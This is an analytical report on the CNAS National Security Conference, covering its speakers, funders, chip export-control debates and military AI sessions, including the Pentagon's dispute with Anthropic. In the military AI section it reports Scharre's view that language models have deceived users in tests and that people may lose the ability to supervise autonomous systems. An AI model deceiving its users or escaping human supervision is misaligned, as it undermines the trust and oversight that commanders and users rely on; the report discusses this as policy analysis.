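# The CNAS National Security Conference and what its sessions say about AI

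## What the conference is, who speaks, and what a session can show

The CNAS National Security Conference is a public event on American defense and foreign policy held each June, normally over one day in Washington. Its host, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is a private think tank that researches policy and tries to influence policymakers. Legislators, military officers, diplomats, company executives and CNAS's own researchers speak there, and artificial intelligence is now a regular topic. How much the recordings reveal about what people in Washington think about AI depends on who is speaking and in what job.

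Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, according to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CNAS calls itself independent and bipartisan. Both founders have held senior posts under Democratic presidents, and its current chief executive, Richard Fontaine, was foreign policy adviser to the Republican senator John McCain. CNAS has 45 to 50 full-time employees in seven research programs, one of which covers technology and national security. It takes no institutional position on policy questions, so its researchers speak for themselves on stage.

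### Format, access and recordings

Most sessions are panels or one-on-one interviews. In 2025 CNAS scheduled ten of them between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., eight lasting 40 minutes and two lasting 30. Each person on a panel of three or four gets perhaps ten minutes, which is rarely long enough to defend the position they state.

Anyone can watch the stream for free, but people who wanted to attend the June 2026 edition in person had to apply and be approved, according to CNAS's *New Rules* page. CNAS's audience figures are hard to reconcile. Its FAQ mentions more than 800 people, while CNAS (2025) expected "200+ guests" in its 2025 sponsorship brochure. The online audience is larger but has shrunk. CNAS's *2024 National Security Conference Sponsorship Opportunity* (2024) put livestream attendance in 2023 at more than 13,000. In 2024 it was just over 4,000, with some 4,500 further views of the videos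 afterwards. Speakers can assume that much of this professional audience works in their field.

CNAS held the conference online from 2020 to 2023, and its *Schedule* for 2023 lists sessions over three days. In 2024 the conference returned to an in-person format in Washington and was also streamed.

| Year | Date | Theme | Form | Main AI or technology session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June 21 | Strategic Competition | In person | – |
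| 2019 | June | – | In person | A session on AI |
| 2020–2022 | June | – | Online | – |
| 2023 | June 6–8 | American Power and Purpose | Online, three days | Interview with Bonnie Jenkins |
| 2024 | June 6 | High Stakes | In person and streamed | AI among the announced topics |
| 2025 | June 3 | America's Edge: Forging the Future | In person and streamed | Powering the AI Revolution |
| 2026 | June 11 | New Rules | In person by approval, and streamed | Setting the Rules for AI Warfare |

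A dash marks information missing from the record. The CNAS FAQ gives the conference's format for the years it was held online but not its themes, and the CNAS event page for 2018 links to the videos but doesn't list the sessions.

CNAS (2025) directs viewers to the conference website for recordings of the 2025 sessions, and CNAS (2026) posted a YouTube playlist for 2026. Older sessions are on the video and event pages of the main CNAS site. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a larger Washington think tank, offers a transcript of every panel at its *2026 Global Security Forum*, whereas CNAS points the public to video for its 2025 and 2026 conferences. CNAS staff post short quotations on the day of the conference, but these need checking against the recording. One post from 2026 quotes a retired general describing military missions "from undersea to outpace," where he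 presumably said "outer space."

The June conference is one of more than 200 events a year that CNAS advertises to its corporate partners, and some of the others are easy to confuse with it. The AI and Global Security Summit, for instance, was a separate gathering in November 2017. The Pitch, a competition for new policy ideas, began as a separate event in June 2020, but by 2023 it was the closing item of the conference.

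### What a session is evidence of

A session can be evidence of government policy when a serving official speaks, meaning someone who held an executive-branch or military post on that day. These officials seldom improvise. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the military has long had procedures for clearing speeches, conferences and interviews. A general's remarks on stage are therefore likely to be close to what the department is prepared to defend. But a directive, a license rule or a budget line is better evidence of what the government does, which sometimes differs from what officials say on stage.

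The date of a session matters as much as the speaker's name, because speakers move in and out of government. In June 2023 Ely Ratner was assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, and when he discussed the region with CNAS's Lisa Curtis, he was describing policy he was responsible for. In June 2026 he discussed the same region with Curtis again, this time as a principal at the Marathon Initiative, a policy research group. He presumably knew no less, but he no longer spoke for anyone in government. David Feith, who sat on that 2026 panel, had been senior director for technology and national security on President Trump's National Security Council, but by then he was at the Hudson Institute and had an adjunct post at CNAS. His views on chip exports are those of a well-informed former official, though a viewer who skips the biography could easily take them for the administration's.

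Legislators' appearances offer evidence of whether the two parties agree. CNAS usually invites both. The 2026 conference opened with Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and Jason Crow and Adam Smith, both Democrats. Senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, also appeared. When a Republican and a Democrat endorse the same measure in public, that is some evidence of agreement between the parties, but it is weaker than it seems because the legislators who accept such invitations are not a random draw from Congress. Bacon's biography on the conference page lists four consecutive annual awards as the country's top elected official for bipartisan cooperation. He and Ernst, the two Republicans CNAS named in its recap of the day, had also both announced in 2025 that they would not seek reelection, which leaves a politician freer to depart from the party line. Legislators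 who share a stage can also disagree. On the war with Iran, Bacon called for more military pressure, and Crow mocked the repeated announcements of victory.

CNAS staff are on nearly every panel, and what they say is evidence of the host's research agenda. Of the fifteen people on the speaker list that CNAS had posted by May 2025, nine worked for CNAS. A tenth, Flournoy, was listed as managing partner of the consulting firm WestExec Advisors, but she also co-founded CNAS and chairs its board. In 2026 the discussion of AI in warfare paired Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, with Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Where they agree, their arguments are worth hearing, but both belong to the same institution.

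CNAS also shapes the other sessions, because its researchers choose the topics and usually ask the questions. Scharre interviewed Jenkins in 2023, and Katherine Kuzminski, the director of studies, interviewed an Army general in 2025. An official's answer may be government policy, but CNAS chose to raise the subject, so the amount of time the conference gives to AI is a poor measure of how much the government cares about it.

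### Where the serving officials went

The 2023 program included many serving officials. Jenkins was then under secretary of state for arms control. Julianne Smith, the US ambassador to NATO, appeared with the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, and a panel on the all-volunteer force brought together the assistant secretaries in charge of personnel for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. In 2025 at least two serving officers took part: General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, and Lieutenant General Joseph Ryan, the Army's deputy chief of staff for operations, whom CNAS announced for its *Adaptive and Lethal* session. The May 2025 speaker list has no civilian appointee from the new Trump administration, but it is incomplete, since Ryan is missing too.

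In both 2023 and 2024, CNAS's brochures claimed ten "current officials from the administration and Congress" among the featured speakers. That total is of little use because it counts a junior member of the House the same as a cabinet department's under secretary.

The list that CNAS posted in May 2026 has sixteen people on it, none of whom was serving in the US executive branch. Four are members of Congress, and three are ambassadors to the United States, from Denmark, Sweden and the European Union. Four more are former American officials or officers, including General Charles Q. Brown, Jr., a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other five are CNAS staff.

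Smith, Ernst, and the French and Indian ambassadors were added after the May list, but CNAS's posts from the day itself still name no serving executive-branch official. One could have spoken during the times the posts don't cover, roughly 10 to 11 in the morning and 2 to 3:40 in the afternoon. In its recap, CNAS mentions discussions of economic statecraft and cybersecurity, which match none of the sessions in the posts and probably filled some of that time. But it would be odd for CNAS to publicize four European ambassadors and omit an American under secretary, so it is more likely that no serving executive-branch official came.

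The Pentagon's restrictions on outside events are the obvious possible explanation. In July 2025, a month after that year's conference, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum and began vetting every outside event its officials were invited to. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) listed CNAS among the think tanks that often host such discussions. The department's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, promised that no official would attend events by "America Last organizations." On September 15, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the rules in a memo. Axios described them as broad enough to let the department refuse almost any engagement that might produce bad news. Hegseth did not ban appearances, and he explicitly allowed them at institutions that disagree with the department.

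Relations with CNAS worsened after that. On February 27, Hegseth signed the Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) memo *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), which cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Two of the fellowships were at CNAS. In *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* (2026), Parnell presented the change as a matter of educational rigor. But one criterion for the replacement institutions was "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department," which suggests rigor was not the only concern.

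This makes the Pentagon's policy a plausible explanation for the officials' absence, but not a sufficient one. CSIS lost four fellowships under the same memo, twice as many as CNAS, but its forum on June 30, 2026 still had two Pentagon officials on the agenda, Michael Duffey (the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment) and David Lorch (the director of the Office of Strategic Capital). Losing fellowships therefore did not rule out Pentagon participation in a think tank's events. The Pentagon's rules also do not bind the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House, and nobody from those places appears in the 2026 record either. It is unknown whether CNAS invited officials who declined or invited few in the first place.

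Viewers can use the 2023 conference, with care, as evidence of what the Biden administration wanted on AI. They can learn a good deal from the 2026 conference about Congress, allied governments and former officials, but almost nothing first-hand about the administration making AI policy at the time.

### Who pays

Foreign governments and defense contractors often fund security events like this one, according to Fox News' *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks*, and the worry is that funders buy a platform for their interests. For the 2024 conference, CNAS offered two sponsorship tiers, starting at $15,000 and $25,000, which included tickets, logo placement and access to private events with senior speakers. In 2025 it added a "Visionary" tier at $50,000 or more, limited to five sponsors, which let one senior executive join the program as a panelist or speaker, "selected in consultation with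 CNAS." The 2026 page lists the same three tiers.

A company executive may therefore be on a panel because CNAS wanted that person's expertise, because the company paid for a package, or both. The same uncertainty arises at other conferences. At the 2026 CSIS forum, the chief executive of the main sponsor, the defense company Leonardo DRS, gave opening remarks and sat on a panel about defense manufacturing.

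CNAS has regular donors in addition to the day's sponsors. Companies can join a year-round partnership at $35,000, $65,000 or $125,000 and up; the two higher levels include reserved seats at the conference, and the highest adds its VIP events. CNAS publishes its donors' names each year, and InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reproduces the list for fiscal year 2020. The defense contractor Northrop Grumman gave at least $500,000 that year. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Lockheed Martin each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, while Amazon Web Services, Palantir and the chip designer Qualcomm each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Among government donors, the State Department was in the top bracket and two Pentagon offices were in the one below. InfluenceWatch is a project of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of many nonprofits, but the names and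 brackets come from CNAS's own disclosure. The list is also six years old, so it is weak evidence of who paid for the 2026 sessions.

Between 2019 and 2023, according to the same account, Pentagon contractors gave CNAS about $6.7 million, the US government about $4 million and foreign governments about $2.8 million. CNAS's revenue was between $11 million and $19 million a year for most of that period, so contractors supplied about a tenth of it. For AI, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk, now matters more. Grant records for 2025 show $8.3 million from it for work on AI policy and security. The same sum also appears under its partner, the Good Ventures Foundation, but the two entries are almost certainly one grant. Even if that grant covers several years, it is larger than the contractors' five-year total. Contractors gain when the Pentagon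 buys faster, while a funder worried about AI risk may well want more caution, so CNAS's funders do not all have the same interests.

CNAS answers the worry with a written policy. It claims sole editorial control over its research, and the CNAS funding guidelines expressly extend that control to events. Donors must accept this as a condition of giving, CNAS allows anonymous gifts only as an exception for individuals, and it does not lobby. The policy constrains donors who want to dictate a conclusion, but it does less to limit their influence over which subjects get a research program and which executives get to speak. The speaking slot in the 2025 brochure shows that CNAS sees no conflict between editorial control and a sponsor's place on the program.

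Fontaine is also a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. The trust can elect members of Anthropic's board. The company has a direct interest in chip export rules and in the terms on which the military uses AI, both regular subjects at the conference. CNAS discloses his trust membership in his biography on the 2026 conference page. At that conference, he interviewed Senator Gallego in a session that touched on how slowly the armed forces adopt AI. The funding guidelines cover donors' money and staff who work on political campaigns, but have no provision for outside posts like his.

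## The case for leading in AI through chips and electricity

Training and running AI models takes compute, which requires chips and electricity. People who hold this position conclude that the country with the most of both will have the best AI, and with it an economic and military advantage. The briefers in FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) summarize the idea as "compute is power." Supporters want the United States to build data centers and power plants faster at home and to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

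David Feith, the former Trump White House official who sat on the 2026 Indo-Pacific panel, made this case much more fully in the Senate on the same day. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) listed talent, capital, energy, data and compute as the ingredients of the contest with China, and said compute would likely be decisive. The argument has five steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

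| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| More compute makes better AI | Efficient methods, or copying a rival's model, can't make up for a large shortage |
| The US and its allies control the best chips | China can't soon make comparable chips in quantity |
| The US can power the chips it keeps | Power plants, transmission lines and permits arrive in time |
| Export controls keep compute from China | Smuggling and rental abroad stay small, and allies cooperate |
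| The lead is worth its price | Lost sales and China's reaction cost less than the delay gains |

The evidence is strongest on chip supply. According to Feith, the best chips from Nvidia, the American designer that dominates the market, are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Feith wants tighter controls and chose numbers that support them, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly complained about a shortage of advanced chips.

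The American position is weaker on electricity. Feith grants that China has enormous energy resources, and CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* describes quick access to power for large data centers as by far the most pressing American need.

### From "leadership" to power plants

In 2019 the conference was still treating the subject in general terms. In the panel in CNAS's *American Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), speakers discussed how the United States could maintain its lead in AI in a new era of global competition. The panel included Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Amanda Askell of OpenAI, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, and Kara Frederick and Elsa Kania of CNAS. Earlier that year, in February, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios had visited CNAS to discuss President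 Trump's executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, according to CNAS's *The White House* (2019).

CNAS held *Tech Tipping Points* (2024) in June 2024, more than a year and a half after the United States began restricting chip exports to China. The 40-minute session consisted of very short presentations on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Four of the five speakers, Vivek Chilukuri, Sam Howell, Caleb Withers and Bill Drexel, had CNAS posts. The fifth, Tim Fist, was at the Institute for Progress. CNAS billed the session as a forecast, but its program lists no predictions that a reader could now check. In a report published a week earlier (CNAS, 2024), Howell warned that quantum computing could break encryption and speed up weapons development, but these risks are hard to score because they have no dates attached.

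CNAS's session *Powering the AI Revolution* (2025), held on June 3, started from the premise that American power generation, transmission and regulation were already struggling to keep up with AI. The panel's task was to find specific reforms to close the gap. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, joined Janet Egan of CNAS, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Thomas Hochman of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Michael Polsky, founder and chief executive of the energy developer Invenergy. Polsky knows better than most what holds up a power project, and his company also gains when permits come faster. Nobody on the panel represented the households and businesses that compete with data centers for electricity.

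The session also covered the Gulf states, which have the energy and capital to host large data centers. President Trump had just announced major AI deals there and dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In a report that July, launched at CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Egan argued that Washington should promote American AI infrastructure abroad while preserving its edge at the frontier (CNAS, 2025). These aims are in tension because a data center in the Gulf eases the power shortage at home but also puts advanced chips where Chinese customers may be able to rent them. Feith named the Middle East as one of the places where Chinese customers already rent such chips.

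The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the panel. The plan called for faster permits for data centers and the use of federal land to build them, which closely fits the session's agenda. This is not evidence that the session influenced the plan, because the idea was circulating under both parties before the panel. In January 2025, President Biden had ordered federal agencies to make sites available for AI data centers. Egan and Chilukuri's documented involvement with the plan came after its publication, when they explained it in the CNAS video *Unpacking the New AI Action Plan* (2025).

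Egan soon decided that the measures were too small. She argued in NOTUS (2025) that October that permits and federal land would not meet the demand, and that the government might have to put AI ahead of other users of electricity. It could do so through the Defense Production Act, which lets it move priority orders to the front of the line, or by overriding states' decisions on transmission lines. This proposal is much harder to win support for than faster permits, because other users would have to wait for power.

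### Are export controls the main brake on Chinese labs?

At the 2026 conference, Feith, a former official, said that the main thing holding back Chinese AI labs was "the compute constraints and the U.S. and allied export controls." CNAS posted a clip of the remark that afternoon. He was claiming both that Chinese labs lack compute and that American and allied policy is the reason.

The first claim is well supported. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China would own less than 5 percent of the American total in 2026. A more direct indication comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cited unnamed sources in November. They said that Moonshot, a Chinese lab that normally leaves about six months between major releases, expects the gap to grow to a year or more if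 it loses all its overseas computing. If more efficient methods could easily replace chips, losing that computing wouldn't double the wait.

Yet Chinese labs are not far behind the frontier despite the shortage. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, codes well, costs little and is free to download. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a CNAS researcher's article in Just Security, reports that this combination alarmed national security officials. Even after the autumn's restrictions, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. That is a small gap for a country with a twentieth of the compute. It may be partly because much American compute serves customers instead of training new models. Chinese labs have also had two sources of help that figures for domestic chips leave out.

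Some American chips reach Chinese companies despite export controls. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of roughly 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the range ran from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted servers to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centers. King calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. China would still have only about 8 percent of the American total, so the gap can stay very wide even if the controls leak badly.

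The other source of help is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many queries and trains its own model on the answers. Feith told the senators that Chinese labs do this at scale and that the administration had so far only complained about it. Export controls on chips do little to stop it. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their technical defenses at about the time the Commerce Department restricted rented chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese lab Z.AI, to both measures. The Commerce rule was then a week old and gave existing data centers 90 days to obtain a license. Some operators may have cut off Chinese customers early, but the companies' own defenses could account for much of the delay, so it is poor evidence that export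 controls work.

Feith's own testimony also weakens his second claim. By his account, enforcement had weakened and a gap in the rules had let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwells, for months. China had also received none of the slightly older H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell it, possibly because Beijing didn't want them. If so, American controls don't fully explain the shortage. Controls on the machines that make chips support his claim better. Since 2019 the Netherlands, working with the United States, has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, which helps explain why Huawei makes so few good chips. Compute is probably the main limit on Chinese labs, and controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason, more so than the chip rules in force when he spoke in June.

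### Self-reliance and lost sales

Critics object that controls push China to do without American technology. Speakers on a panel described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* accepted that the restrictions had preserved an American advantage at the frontier, but raised the concern that the restrictions had also sped up Chinese investment in chip design, packaging and software. Lawfare published a related objection, that controls on supply strengthen the system of incentives that drives China to acquire the technology, and that Chinese cities now compete to subsidize AI firms' computing. The expert comment in WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) holds that restricting chips alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI.

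Feith answers that China would pursue its own chips in any case, because it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. These examples show that China needs no provocation to try, but the critics worry that controls speed up the effort, and the examples don't rule that out.

The H200 decision partly tests whether export controls are driving China's push for self-reliance. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the chip to China, and in January the Commerce Department set the terms in the Federal Register (2026). Sellers could ship China at most half as many as they shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorized remote users. If controls were driving the push, relaxing them should have slowed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)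 found no sign of a slowdown by February and concluded that the sales policy would help Chinese labs in the short term without altering the push for a domestic supply. Two months is a short trial, and years of controls may already have persuaded Beijing that it can't count on American suppliers. But critics who want to reopen sales now have to explain why selling chips would slow a policy that China has continued even while the chips were on offer.

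The H200 decision also shows how far the administration had moved from the position that CNAS's researchers and Feith were defending. Egan and her colleague James Sanders warned of the consequences of selling these chips, and CNAS (2026) later promoted her case for also restricting chipmaking equipment. A viewer who assumed the CNAS speakers represented Washington's view would have missed that the White House was loosening one control while promising to tighten others.

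While chips are scarce, American firms appear to lose little immediately by not selling them to China. CNAS (2026) found in May that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, and that Google and Anthropic were both struggling to meet demand. In such a market, Nvidia can find other buyers for the chips it can't sell in China. The long-term loss is harder to dismiss, because Chinese chipmakers can use revenue from a protected home market to improve and then compete abroad. Feith replies that the United States should also care about its share of the world market in models and cloud services, where selling chips to China would strengthen its rivals. His argument depends on Huawei staying behind. It also doesn't address the risk, which Jack Shanahan raised on the same stage that day, that racing could itself create instability.

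### The rule on remote access

Opinion on Chinese access to rented chips has changed quickly. In May 2023, researchers writing for CSET (2023), a Georgetown University center, advised against a general ban on Chinese access to cloud computing because they thought it would be unworkable and possibly harmful. CNAS also carried their post. The Biden administration issued a restriction in its last days anyway, and the Trump administration undid it. The House then passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would extend export controls to the cloud (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. House passes bill*). In June 2026, Feith urged the Senate to pass it.

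The administration's rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

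Nothing public connects Feith or the conference to the drafting of the rule, though its timing and authorship could suggest a link. The rule came five months after Feith gave his advice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export controls, but BIS (2026) announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, where Feith used to work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. There was also a more immediate pressure. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that the rule came amid a scandal at Nvidia and suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had sold Chinese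 firms remote access to American chips.

The rule also covers less than the bill Feith supported. BIS aimed it at data centers in third countries, and a license requirement on exports doesn't obviously apply to chips that never leave the United States. Feith had pointed out that Chinese companies can rent those too, in places such as Ashburn, Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers toward American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both.

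## The case for rules and human judgment in military AI

Supporters of this position want the armed forces to use AI in almost everything they do, but they also want people to keep judgment over the use of force and governments to agree on limits before a crisis. Their best argument is military. A commander gains little from a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and if two armies let machines respond to each other in seconds, a malfunction could start a fight that neither government chose.

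Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, discussed the government's version of this case at the 2023 conference. Paul Scharre interviewed her on June 6 in a half-hour slot, which CNAS (2023) said would focus on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of guidelines that the United States had unveiled in The Hague that February.

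Scharre, who interviewed Jenkins, is a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The State Department (2023) described the declaration as building on existing Pentagon policy, so Scharre had helped write some of the policy behind it. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), a commentary published that April by his institution, CNAS, called the declaration a good step and urged Washington to bring in its closest allies.

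### What the declaration asks of states

The original text had twelve principles. According to the passages in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, states should keep "a responsible human chain of command and control" over AI-powered weapons and design military AI so that they can shut down a system that misbehaves. The principles cover every military use of AI, as a Lawfare article pointed out, so they apply to software that sorts intelligence as well as to weapons.

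The declaration has no legal force. On the day of its launch, experts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) objected that it was too weak a response to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Lawfare article defends the declaration as a confidence-building measure, like those Cold War rivals used to clarify their intentions and make unintended war less likely. This aim is more modest than banning the weapons, and a voluntary declaration can serve it if the main military powers take part.

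When Jenkins spoke, the declaration was still an American statement. It had 32 endorsers by November 1, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). Some of these states have no defense treaty with the United States, which CNAS (2024) took as a sign of real outreach.

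American support for the declaration now looks doubtful. In February 2026, 40 states endorsed a document called "Pathways to Action" at the third summit in the series that began in The Hague. More than 60 had endorsed its predecessor in 2024. Neither the United States nor China signed the new document, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, although both had signed the broad statement in 2023. Declining to sign doesn't cancel the declaration, and the refusal may have had little to do with AI. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for some countries' reluctance to sign joint texts. It is unclear whether the administration still treats the declaration as its policy.

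### The 2026 panel

No official was on stage to explain that policy during the June 2026 conference's discussion of AI warfare. David McKenzie moderated, and the speakers were Scharre and Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general who retired in 2020 after 36 years in uniform. Shanahan was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program, and then of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He criticizes the use of Maven, which has since grown into the system that helped the military find targets in Iran.

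CNAS posted short quotations from Shanahan and Scharre during the session. Shanahan said AI could make "every single military mission" more effective and efficient, but he also saw "a real danger of global instability" in racing dynamics, where each country speeds up because it believes its rival is doing so. Scharre said that some human involvement in the use of force would be essential, and that the defense community and AI developers should talk to each other more to deal with AI's limitations.

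In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre argued that drone swarms will overwhelm human defenders, who will respond with more autonomous systems of their own. As people hand over more tasks, they will lose the ability to supervise the machines and will have to trust them. But language models produce false statements and answers that match what users want to hear, and an enemy can feed them false data. In tests, some have deceived their users, which Scharre considers a new kind of insider threat. He doesn't regard autonomy as inherently illegal or unethical, but he wants rules because armed forces need weapons that work as intended.

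The panel took its title from that article, which came out on March 4. Six days later Scharre and Shanahan discussed the same subject at an online event, CNAS's *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley* (2026), and on March 25 CNAS held another about Project Maven. The June panel returned to a theme that CNAS's own researchers had chosen, so it is much better evidence of CNAS's agenda than of the administration's. But the subject was already in the news when the article appeared, days after the United States went to war with Iran and the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers.

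### AI targeting in the war with Iran

Shanahan explained the existing rules at a separate event around the time of the conference, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but it calls for appropriate levels of human judgment. It also requires two senior reviews of a weapon that selects its own targets, one before design and one before fielding. Shanahan said the directive's human judgment standard is different from "meaningful human control," a phrase people often use in international talks.

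Maven mostly raises a different problem, because it helps people choose targets and doesn't attack anything itself. It combines about 170 sources of information. After the system helps find a possible target, staff nominate it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to strike. If the target has just appeared on the battlefield, the process can take less than ten minutes. Shanahan worries that a command under pressure to find more targets will start rubber-stamping them.

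Scharre wrote in CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and that AI helped to synthesize intelligence, prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke alongside Shanahan at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the strikes took place over about 38 days. He estimated that a thousand strikes in a day would leave roughly 70 seconds for each decision.

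That estimate assumes that one reviewer handles every target in turn. Several teams can work at once, and staff prepare many targets before a war begins. The campaign also averaged closer to 340 strikes a day over the 38 days. So the 70-second figure illustrates the worry but doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions, which leaves open how much they can check first.

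No error rate for the Iran strikes is public either. Feldstein cited reports of an error rate of about 10 percent for Israeli targeting systems in Gaza. He considers those systems similar to Maven, but the Israeli military has different procedures.

On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in Minab. Shanahan stressed that he had few facts, but he doubted that AI was the root cause. He thought the site was already in a target database as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that analysts had failed to notice a school had moved in. He suggested that AI might have caught the mistake by checking the site against sources such as Google Maps. If he is right, the strike supports both using more AI and allowing more time to review targets. It also suggests that human approval offers little protection when it relies on old information.

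Shanahan's other main concern was the use of the newest commercial models in combat operations. He wanted the Pentagon to experiment with them in isolation first and get independent evaluations, and he wasn't convinced it was doing so. He also wanted to see a comparison, after a war, of people working alone, machines working alone and the two together. He pointed out that human analysts have biases too, and he had sometimes felt that the Pentagon was holding machines to a higher standard than people. He liked about 80 percent of the department's January 2026 AI strategy but objected to its putting speed above everything else. He was also angered by its promise to use only models that provide "objective truth," since no model can do that.

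### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was one of the models in Maven. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

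In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk. The government more often applies that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

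The war began the day after Hegseth's deadline, and the military reportedly used Claude in the strikes, according to CNAS's *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026). The Pentagon's case for calling Claude a security risk rests on the military's dependence on it. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions could shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

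Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits them after review. So Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing about who should set the limit. The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to letting suppliers do it, since each model might then come with its own rules of war. But under "any lawful use," the only limits besides the law are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. In his March article, Scharre approved of the department's focus on speed and said its procedures for checking that AI works needed to catch up, but he didn't settle who should set the limit. CNAS's chief executive also has a seat on Anthropic's trust, which is relevant when weighing CNAS's treatment of the dispute.

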